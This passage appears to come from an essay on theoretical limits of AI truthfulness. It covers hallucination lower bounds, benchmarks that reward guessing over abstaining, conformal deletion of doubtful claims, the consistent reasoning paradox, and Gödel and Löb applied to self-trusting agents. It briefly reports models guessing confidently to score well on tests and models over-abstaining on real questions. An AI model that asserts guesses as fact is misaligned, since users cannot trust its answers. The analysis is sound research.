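The two theorems are compatible because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose a question has one character with probability 1/2, two characters with probability 1/4, and in general n characters with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose also that a model is right about every question of up to 20 characters and wrong about every longer one. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but the probability that a user asks one of them is

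2⁻²¹ + 2⁻²² + 2⁻²³ + … = 2⁻²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. Someone who asked a thousand questions a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for the first error.

Suzuki and colleagues note that engineers already accept this kind of risk in data compression. A basic theorem by Claude Shannon guarantees efficient compression only for a set of messages that almost certainly includes the one sent.

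### The price of enough good data

The positive theorem requires every training answer to be correct and the training questions to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. To calculate in advance how many examples are enough, we also need to know how quickly questions become rarer as they get longer.

The training method in the proof, Rote Memorizer, builds a lookup table of every training example. It repeats the stored answer when it gets the same question again and outputs nothing for any other question. Suzuki and colleagues use it only to prove the theorem and do not recommend it in practice. A blank output can count as an error in their framework, but it is not a false statement, so Rote Memorizer never asserts a falsehood if its training answers are true.

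But it needs an enormous amount of data. In the example above, more than 99% of questions have eight characters or fewer. If questions use 26 letters and a space, the formula in the proof still gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ training examples for 99% confidence that the error probability is below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the data needed in the worst case, when knowing the answer to one question may not help with another. They conclude that practical models have to use patterns in language, not that they need this much data.

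The positive theorem shows that a model can make infinitely many errors without making them often. It does not show that any existing model is reliable. Suzuki and colleagues argue that when hallucinations are common enough to cause trouble, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

### Facts that appear only once

Rote Memorizer has no answer when a question is new. Turing found a way to estimate how often something new will turn up, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose an ecologist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of its species in the catch. The next butterfly then has an estimated 20% chance of belonging to a species the ecologist has not caught yet.

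Kalai and Vempala apply this estimate to facts in training data. They distinguish arbitrary facts, which don't follow from a general rule, from systematic ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example of an arbitrary fact. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, and a model can work it out without having seen that pair of numbers.

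Their result concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. This tends to make a model calibrated, meaning that statements it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. Suppose 20% of the facts people write about some subject are missing from the training data. A calibrated model must then produce statements it has not seen about 20% of the time. If the facts are arbitrary, the model can't tell the true unseen statements from the false ones. There are usually far more false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces will be false.

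We cannot count the missing facts directly, but we can estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small corrections.

One correction shrinks as the training data grows, and the other is small when plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. If half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of what it writes on that subject. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so this result doesn't imply that a model must make them up.

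*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It connects writing valid statements to sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can be used to sort statements if we treat as valid those to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of valid statements and random errors.

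Birthdays illustrate this because each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. Suppose a model learns from a billion examples, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The theorem's corrections then total about one percentage point, so a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 19% of the time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

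Unlike the diagonal arguments, these results concern how often errors occur. *Innovation* (2026) also distinguishes showing that hallucination must exist from estimating its rate. The formula is only a rough guide, because experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the exact effects of one-time facts and miscalibration varied considerably with the model and the data.

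These results also don't make hallucination inevitable, as both papers by Kalai and his coauthors point out. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The lower bound allows this because the system is not calibrated in the required sense, meaning that it does not reproduce the statistics of its training text.

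Other errors come from a poor model or from bad data. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data, and they can give wrong answers to questions unlike those in that data, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead.

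### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through this stage partly because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

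"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability p earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average by answering. This is positive only if p is greater than 0.9, so a model with a lower probability of being right scores better by abstaining.

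### Error rates in 2026

According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found hallucination rates from 22% to 94% among 26 leading models. When the test conditions changed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that of DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) found much lower rates for three leading models of 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 hallucinated on about 16% to 19% of questions in one version of the test, and on 7% to 8% in another. Refusals did not count as hallucinations. On average, the models tested were wrong 31.7% of the time when the answer was a number or statistic, but less than 9% of the time when it was a year, decade or historical period.

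The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six older open models about concepts that do not exist. They hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so some of their caution prevented correct answers.

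None of these figures measures an effect of undecidability. A person can look up a statistic or find out that a concept is invented without solving the halting problem. The tests also use different questions and count errors differently, so comparing a 7% rate on one with a 94% rate on another does not show which model is more truthful.

### Deleting doubtful claims

It is possible to guarantee a low error rate without making the model itself more accurate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this by deleting the claims in an answer that are most likely to be wrong. The method is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a safety margin for new cases. For a 90% guarantee, it could work like this:

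1. Collect the model's answers to 99 typical questions and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, and have people check which claims are true.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims.
4. Sort the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and choose the 90th.
5. When the model answers a new question, delete every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff.

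The new answer also has a lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims, although we don't know what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, this cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chosen cutoff therefore has at least a 90% chance of being high enough to leave only true claims in the answer.

This reasoning holds regardless of how the model works or how good its confidence scores are, but the method has to delete more text when the scores are poor. In tests on factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto achieved guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

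Deleting a claim from a chain of reasoning can remove support for later steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. It measures factuality against a chosen body of knowledge, so mistakes in that knowledge would weaken the guarantee.

A 90% guarantee allows one answer in ten to contain a falsehood. The percentage is a rate over a long series of answers, not a probability assigned to a single mathematical sentence.

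### Questions chosen by an opponent

An average over typical questions can hide a subject on which a system always fails. Suppose 10% of users' questions are about drug doses, and the system gets all of these wrong and everything else right. It is right 90% of the time, but a pharmacist who asks only about doses always gets wrong answers. Developers could calibrate the system separately on questions about doses, but only if they thought of that subject in advance.

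An opponent can search for questions that cause failures and ask only those. Kalai and Vempala note that invented prompts can also cause hallucinations, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true ending. Rewording a question may cause a failure too, and the consistent reasoning paradox is an argument that AI must err if it is required to give equivalent questions the same answer.

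Neither conformal guarantees nor Suzuki's theorem covers an opponent who can choose questions after seeing what the model gets wrong. Conformal guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the ones used to set the cutoff, and Suzuki's theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions.

Diagonal arguments are more relevant here, because an opponent can ask about the model's own answer. But the opponent in Xu's theorems is more powerful than any real one, because it sees the model's answers before choosing what is true. A real opponent can choose the questions but not the facts, and cannot force a false answer from a model that is allowed to abstain.

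## Does saying "I don't know" restore the guarantee?

An assistant that always answers "I don't know" is truthful but useless. Searcher abstains only when it finds no proof, so abstention can restore the promise never to assert a falsehood without making an assistant useless, though the assistant will leave some questions unanswered.

The consistent reasoning paradox is a theorem about this trade-off. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, prove it for problems that look like school arithmetic.

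### One problem, many wordings

People usually give the same answer to "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" Bastounis and colleagues call this consistent reasoning. A consistent system that is right about one wording of a problem is also right about every equivalent wording.

Their main example is a patient, Jen, who needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments. Each treatment delivers the drug at its own rate per second, and the task is to choose how long each should last to minimize the total time. If one treatment is faster, Jen should get only that one. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, for example, she should get only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to two seconds is equally good.

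Each wording of the problem has to describe the two rates. A program can easily recognize that "1/2", "0.5" and "one divided by two" describe the same number. But Bastounis and colleagues also allow describing a number by a program, a method Turing introduced in 1936. Given any n, the program outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number.

### A rate that depends on another program

We can write two such programs whose outputs depend on another program, P. When someone asks for a rate to within 2⁻ⁿ, each program runs P for n steps. If P has not stopped by then, it outputs 1/2. If P stopped at step t, one of the rates is slightly lower than 1/2, and P's output determines which.

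| What P does | First rate | Second rate | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at step t and prints 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ | Only the first treatment |
| Stops at step t and prints 2 | 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ | 1/2 | Only the second treatment |
| Never stops | 1/2 | 1/2 | Any split that adds up to two seconds |

Each rate is a definite number, and its program is always accurate enough. If P stops at a step t later than n, the output 1/2 may be wrong by 4⁻ᵗ, which is less than the permitted error of 2⁻ⁿ.

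If P stops at step 10 and prints 1, the second rate is 1/2 − 1/1,048,576, so Jen should get only the first treatment. But anyone who runs the rate programs with n = 9 or less gets 1/2 for both rates.

To defeat an assistant that always answers, we choose a P, called Spoiler, that works like Contrary, the program that defeated Predictor. Spoiler gives the assistant the dosage question in which the rates depend on what Spoiler prints, then prints the number that makes the assistant's answer wrong. If the assistant recommends only the second treatment, Spoiler prints 1, which makes the second treatment slower. If the assistant recommends anything else, Spoiler prints 2, which makes the second treatment alone the correct plan.

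The trouble comes from comparing two real numbers, each given by a program that approximates it with fractions to any desired accuracy. If the numbers differ, accurate enough fractions show which is larger. If they are equal, the fractions always agree to within their possible error, but no finite set of them rules out a tiny difference.

### The specialist and the generalist

Part I of the paradox concerns a collection of dosage problems, each with one fixed wording. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a program they call SpecialBot answers all of them correctly. Only one of the problems has equal rates, and SpecialBot's code contains that problem's wording and a correct answer. For any other wording, SpecialBot compares the rates until it finds a difference. If someone rewords the problem with equal rates, SpecialBot searches forever and outputs nothing.

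Part II shows that a program that accepts every wording and always answers must err infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. If it made only finitely many errors, a lookup table could correct them all, producing a program that never errs, which is impossible.

Bastounis and colleagues find it paradoxical that a program can be right about every problem yet must err once it accepts other descriptions of the same problems. But SpecialBot's advantage is one memorized sentence. The proof shows that a suitable SpecialBot exists for each list of wordings, but not how to find the wording it should memorize. Similarly, some program prints the right answer to a given open question, but nobody knows which program does.

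Solving the dosage problem does not require an assistant to determine whether the rates are equal, because either treatment is a correct choice if they are. Bastounis and colleagues prove that solving the problem in every wording is strictly easier than matching each wording to the problem it describes, although no program can do either.

### Catching the errors

A second program might check the assistant's answers. According to Part III, any checker that always gives a verdict is wrong infinitely often, even if it also receives a correct plan. Suppose the assistant recommends the second treatment, and the checker is told that "only the first treatment" is a correct plan. The assistant is wrong if the first treatment is faster but right if the rates are equal, and the checker can't tell which is true from that plan alone.

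Flipping coins does not help the checker. Suppose a randomized checker has a better than even chance of giving the right verdict on every question in some collection. An ordinary program can then try all sequences of coin flips of increasing length until one verdict has more than half of the total probability. That verdict must be right, so the ordinary program is a perfect checker for the collection.

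Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an artificial general intelligence cannot be "almost sure" of its answers, which goes further than the theorem. The probability in the theorem comes from the checker's coin flips on a fixed question, and the checker must be right with probability above one half on every question. A checker could fall short of that on some questions and still be right about 999 of every thousand answers that users see.

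### Right answers without proofs

According to Part IV, an assistant can give a correct answer that nobody can prove correct from the usual axioms. One example uses the 215-state machine from the Busy Beaver record, which stops only if ZF is inconsistent. Let this machine be P, and treat its stopping as printing 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops and both rates are 1/2. "One second of each treatment" is then a correct plan, but ZF cannot prove that it is. ZF can prove that "only the first treatment" is correct, because the second treatment is never faster. An assistant that must justify its answers can therefore choose that plan without losing anything.

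For some other wordings, no plan has a proof. If every wording had a plan with a proof, a program could search through proofs until it found one, and would solve the problem in every wording, which Part II rules out. This reasoning assumes, as Bastounis and colleagues do, that if the axioms prove that a program stops, it does.

### An assistant that gives up

Part V describes an assistant that is consistent and never wrong. Given a wording and a time limit, it computes the two rates more and more accurately. Once its estimates differ by more than their possible error, it names the faster treatment and gives a proof. If time runs out first, it answers "I don't know."

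This assistant never solves the tied problem in any wording. It solves every other problem in every wording if the time limit is long enough, but no program can always calculate a sufficient limit in advance. If one could, we could wait that long and, if no answer came, conclude that the rates were equal. The wait can be very long because the rates can be nearly equal. If P is the five-state Busy Beaver champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, they differ by only about one part in 2 to the power of 94 million.

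Bastounis and colleagues describe the boundary between answered and unanswered questions with an "I don't know" function. Its value is 1 for a question that the assistant answers when it has enough time, and 0 for a question on which it abstains whatever the time limit. They prove that a designer who wants an assistant that never errs and eventually answers exactly the questions in some set needs two things:

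- The set must be computably enumerable.
- Some program must answer every question in the set correctly.

Searcher meets both conditions because a program can list the sentences that Peano arithmetic proves or refutes. If the assistant has no adjustable time limit, the first condition becomes stricter and requires the set to be decidable. So no such assistant can abstain on all the tied wordings and answer all the others.

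Bastounis and colleagues call an assistant trustworthy if it is never wrong, which is separate from whether people can know that it is never wrong. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* finds further limits on whether people can know this, even for systems that abstain.

They also suggest that a chatbot could call the dosage program whenever a prompt identifies a question as a dosage problem, and that engineers could add similar programs for other subjects. The chatbot would be trustworthy on those subjects, though not on everything else.

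### How far the paradox reaches

Bastounis and colleagues say that the paradox applies to optimization problems throughout medicine, finance and engineering. But a hospital pump's rate is a number such as 0.5 milliliters per second and doesn't depend on whether some program stops. When the rates are ordinary decimals or fractions, a program can compare them exactly and recognize ties. Rewording the rest of the question in English does not bring the paradox back.

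The errors can also be harmless. When P stops at step 10, the wrong treatment takes only about four millionths of a second longer than the right one. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a serious error because they measure how far the chosen durations are from those of a best plan, not how much time is lost. If we ask instead for a plan at most a thousandth of a second slower than the best, one program can find such a plan for every wording. It computes both rates to within a millionth and picks the treatment that looks faster.

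The questions that defeat a particular assistant are long, too. For any number K, Bastounis and colleagues can write K dosage questions that an always-answering assistant gets wrong, each with a length of at most

length of the assistant's code + log₁₀ K + 3,300 characters.

The figure of 3,300 is for MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work. Each of a trillion such questions needs only 12 more characters than a single question would, since log₁₀ of a trillion is 12. Nearly all of the length is the assistant's own code, which Spoiler needs to run the assistant. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, far more text than any chatbot accepts in one question.

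Bastounis and colleagues reply that Spoiler needs only the part of the code that solves such problems, which they expect to be tiny. This is plausible for conventional software, but in a neural network the same parameters contribute to many tasks, so there may be no small part to copy.

They also argue that an AGI cannot have a maximum question length, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 00…01 however many zeros there were, and a machine that matches people must be able to do the same. But the person can skip the zeros, so the example does not show that people can answer arbitrarily long questions in which every character matters, as it may in a program.

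In the paper's examples, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solved one dosage problem and got another wrong. They also failed to judge whether other suggested answers were correct. These examples illustrate the paradox, but a few chatbot errors are not evidence for a theorem about all programs, and better software might avoid them. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that current language models do not strictly fall under the theorem, because it is about systems that are consistent in the formal sense.

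### How often models abstain

Chatbots often fail to abstain on questions far simpler than Spoiler's. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. In its November 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its "high" setting were the most accurate models, at 39% each. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively.

These rates are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. For GPT-5, that was 61% of the questions, and it gave wrong answers to about 81% of those, or 49% of all questions. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, GPT-5 scores about −10 out of 100 and Grok 4 about zero. Ravikumar reports that only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero.

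Knowing more and guessing less are different abilities. *AA-Omniscience* found that Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B had lower accuracy but low hallucination rates. It suggests such models may suit systems that can look up what the model does not know.

Abstention rates also depend on the test. Parra Moyano reported that GPT-5 said "I don't know" more than half the time, but GPT-5 at its high setting abstained on at most about 12% of questions on AA-Omniscience. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the version of the model.

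### Should tests reward abstention?

In a September 2026 paper, Ravikumar argued that benchmarks should reward calibrated abstention, in which a model declines to answer when its probability of being right is too low. The paper distinguishes this from the "I don't know" function, which no test measures directly, and from refusing a dangerous request.

The scoring works like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed, with one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is one point, answering raises a model's average score only if its probability of being right is above 1/2. If the penalty is two points, the threshold rises to 2/3. The computer scientist C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970.

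Ravikumar applied the rule to published results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The models date from 2024, but their results show how much a penalty can change a ranking. The table lists some of these results, with all figures out of 100.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
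| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| A system that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o was right more than seven times as often as Claude 3 Haiku but scored lower because it almost never abstained. The useless system that always abstains scores higher than all of the models. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model has to be right on more than half of the questions it attempts to beat that system, and even o1-preview was right on only 47%.

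A single penalty can therefore put a silent system at the top of a leaderboard. Ravikumar's remedy is to publish scores for a whole range of penalties, so that users can see how costly an error has to be before a model is no longer worth consulting. The paper proposes four changes to benchmarks:

1. Score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.
2. Report how often each model abstains, since 85% accuracy means something different with 5% abstention than with 40%.
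3. Include questions for which abstaining is clearly correct, such as a request for the current time in some town when the model has no clock or internet access.
4. Measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Ravikumar takes seriously the objection that developers have already taught models to abstain more often without any of these changes. He replies that other training can undo this progress, citing a 2025 study by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues. Across 20 datasets, they found that training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak support for Ravikumar's claim that benchmark reform is necessary.

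Rewarding abstention also requires accurate answer keys. One audit found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that sensibly abstains on a faulty question scores lower than one that gives the key's wrong answer. A model can also abstain unevenly, for example by declining medical questions in Swahili more often than equally difficult ones in English.

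The proposal covers only tests with separate, short answers. In a long report or conversation, a model may be able to get some parts right but not others, and Ravikumar leaves open how to score such cases.

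## Can an accurate system be known to be accurate?

Suppose a customer asks an assistant, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" "Yes" is false because the assistant did not answer "no", and "no" is false because it did. An assistant that must answer "yes" or "no" therefore says something false, however much it knows about itself.

The assistant can avoid saying anything false by giving a third answer, "I won't answer that". The correct answer to the customer's question is then "no", and anyone else can say so. The assistant can also say so a moment later, if the customer asks "Did you answer 'no' to my last question?" It has all the information it needs, and is unable to give the correct answer only when replying to the original question, because giving that answer there would make it incorrect.

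A customer who assumes that the assistant never says anything false can conclude in advance that it will not answer "no". This settles a question that the assistant cannot settle. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limit how far a system can rely on the same assumption about itself.

### Gödel's second theorem

Since numbers can encode proofs, arithmetic can express the consistency of a theory as "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Gödel's second theorem is about that sentence:

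*If a theory is consistent, includes Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, it cannot prove its own consistency.*

Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof of the second incompleteness theorem consists essentially of carrying out the first theorem's proof inside the theory. We can illustrate this with the program M, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that M never stops when given its own text, and stops if it finds one.

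1. Suppose M stops when given its own text. Then Peano arithmetic proves that M never stops. But it also proves that M stops, because it can trace the finite run, so it is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, M never stops.
3. This reasoning uses only elementary facts about programs and proofs, so Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, M never stops".
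4. If Peano arithmetic also proved its own consistency, it would prove that M never stops. M would find that proof and stop, and by step 1 Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem is only about what a theory can prove by its own rules. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and other theories can prove that it is. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the statement that it is consistent.

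### Löb's theorem

Users of an assistant want more than consistency, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. They want to know that whatever the assistant proves is true. Tarski's theorem prevents arithmetic from expressing this in one sentence about all of arithmetic, but we can express it for one sentence A at a time: "if A is provable, then A". In *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, Pudlák (2020) calls this the local reflection principle. Löb determined when Peano arithmetic can prove it:

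*If Peano arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A", it also proves A.*

Peano arithmetic can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls this the trivial case, because the conditional adds nothing to a theory that already proves the conjecture.

We can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem:

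1. Suppose Peano arithmetic does not prove A. Then adding "not A" as an axiom gives a consistent theory, because a contradiction would amount to a proof of A.
2. Suppose Peano arithmetic nevertheless proves "if A is provable, then A". The larger theory, which includes "not A", can then infer that Peano arithmetic does not prove A.
3. But "Peano arithmetic does not prove A" is equivalent to "adding 'not A' causes no contradiction". The larger theory has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

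Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable" is itself provable. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is true and unprovable, but the answer for H was not obvious. Peano arithmetic proves "if H is provable, then H", since that is half of the equivalence. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves H, so H is true.

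Searcher, the machine that answers "yes" when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic, therefore cannot prove in general that its "yes" answers are true. It can answer "yes" to "If you can prove Goldbach's conjecture, is it true?" only if it can also answer "yes" to the conjecture itself. The same limit applies to any assistant whose assertions are exactly the theorems of a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

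The limit is not peculiar to formal proofs. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* derives the result from three properties of provability, known as derivability conditions:

- If the theory proves A, it proves that A is provable.
- The theory proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B.
- The theory proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Philosophers and economists often assume the same properties for knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs. It proposes two logics that avoid this. Chalmers's reasoner had the same problem, since its certainty that it did not believe a contradiction led it to believe one.

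### Proofs from a stronger theory

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. ZF, for example, proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. But ZF cannot prove its own soundness, and a theory that proves ZF sound needs a still stronger theory to prove that it is sound itself. At each step, the proof is only as trustworthy as the stronger theory, which assumes more than the theory it certifies.

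Two consistent theories cannot prove each other consistent, so two assistants cannot use this method to get around Gödel's second theorem. Suppose S proved that T is consistent and T proved that S is consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could prove this, since the contradiction can be checked step by step. T would then be inconsistent too, because it also proves that S is consistent. This whole argument can be carried out in S. Since S proves that T is consistent, it would also prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

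Outside proofs are still useful in practice. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison examined HOL Light, a proof assistant whose trusted core is only about 400 lines long. HOL Light cannot prove its own logic consistent, so Harrison added an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets and used the extended system to prove that the ordinary logic is consistent. Harrison also used the ordinary logic to prove the consistency of a weaker one, which lacks the axiom that there are infinitely many objects.

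Neither result is quite what a user wants, but together they cover most of the likely faults. Almost all the programming errors in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables, and such errors cause a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. Harrison verified a detailed model of the core, not the code itself, and left out the core's rules for introducing definitions.

A bug in HOL Light might also have let through a false proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thinks a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would be unlikely to turn up in exactly this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to a differently built system, Isabelle/HOL, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

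### Finite parts and track records

Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it includes induction for every property that arithmetic can express, but each proof uses only finitely many of them. For any finite set of these axioms, Peano arithmetic proves that no contradiction follows.

This is possible because arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. We can rearrange any proof of 0 = 1 from a fixed finite set of axioms so that no line exceeds a certain complexity. Peano arithmetic can then show that every line of such a proof is true, so its last line cannot be 0 = 1. A larger set of axioms may need a definition of truth for more complex sentences, and no single definition works for every set. The separate proofs therefore do not combine into a proof that the whole theory is consistent.

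Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes how close a theory can come to proving its own consistency. For each number g, Peano arithmetic can prove "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". It can also prove that it has such a proof for every g, because if g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, a finite check confirms this, and if g does, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything. But it cannot prove that no g encodes a proof of 0 = 1, because that is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

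A track record is a different kind of evidence. Mathematicians have used Peano arithmetic for over a century without finding a contradiction. Harrison writes that experience shows mainstream proof checkers to be far more reliable than handwritten proofs, although at least one announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem turned out to be the result of a bug. Experience can justify great confidence in a system, but it is weak evidence about questions unlike those already tested, and no finite record proves that a system will never err.

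### Agents that build their successors

Suppose an agent may act only after proving, in some theory, that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will find proofs that the agent has not thought of. The agent needs to show in general that the successor acts only on proofs of safety, and that whatever the theory proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent cannot prove the second claim if the successor uses the same theory.

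Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in the 2013 paper that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor would need a still weaker theory for its own successor, and so on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) explains that some researchers care about the problem because AI systems that improve themselves may far surpass human intelligence, so the first one needs to reason reliably about later versions.

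The obstacle also affects simpler kinds of delegation. In an example from Weaver, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence that would permit some action. The machine can conclude that the sentence is provable, but not that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it has already established that the check will succeed.

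Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine act on any sentence it can prove to be provable. The machine may prove that every case of a general statement is provable without being able to prove the general statement, as with the numbers g above. He therefore adds a predicate, "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. However, it cannot always infer A from "A is assertible", and it cannot assume that every sentence is either assertible or not, so it still does not prove that it is consistent.

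Another remedy is to use stronger assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, programmed a proof assistant to infer A from a proof that A is provable, by assuming that an extremely large set exists. The system the proof assistant reasons about cannot reuse that assumption to justify its own successor. To allow repeated replacements, they assumed an infinite series of ever larger sets.

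A system can also avoid general trust by having every change checked. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes self-modifying programs in which a person or a language model proposes each change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects it. In one of her examples, the checker accepts a change that makes a program multiply a list of numbers, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because existing results stay the same. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The program can modify the checker's criteria, but only if another checker one level up approves. The Löbian obstacle does not arise as long as each change comes with its proof, because no one has to trust proofs in advance.

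Real AI systems seldom act only on proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to modify itself. One condition is that success depends on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. They are dissatisfied with one of their proofs because it comes close to assuming that the agent's future decisions are good.

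### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan turn the trusting customer's argument into a theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They consider systems that may answer "don't know", and define three terms:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. If it chooses its answers partly at random, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
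- A group of people *trust* a system if they all assume that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that an accurate system that people trust cannot be human-level. The problem it fails on is whether a certain program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. In the simplest case, the system, A, always finishes and uses no randomness. The Gödel program, as Panigrahy and Sharan call it, then works like this:

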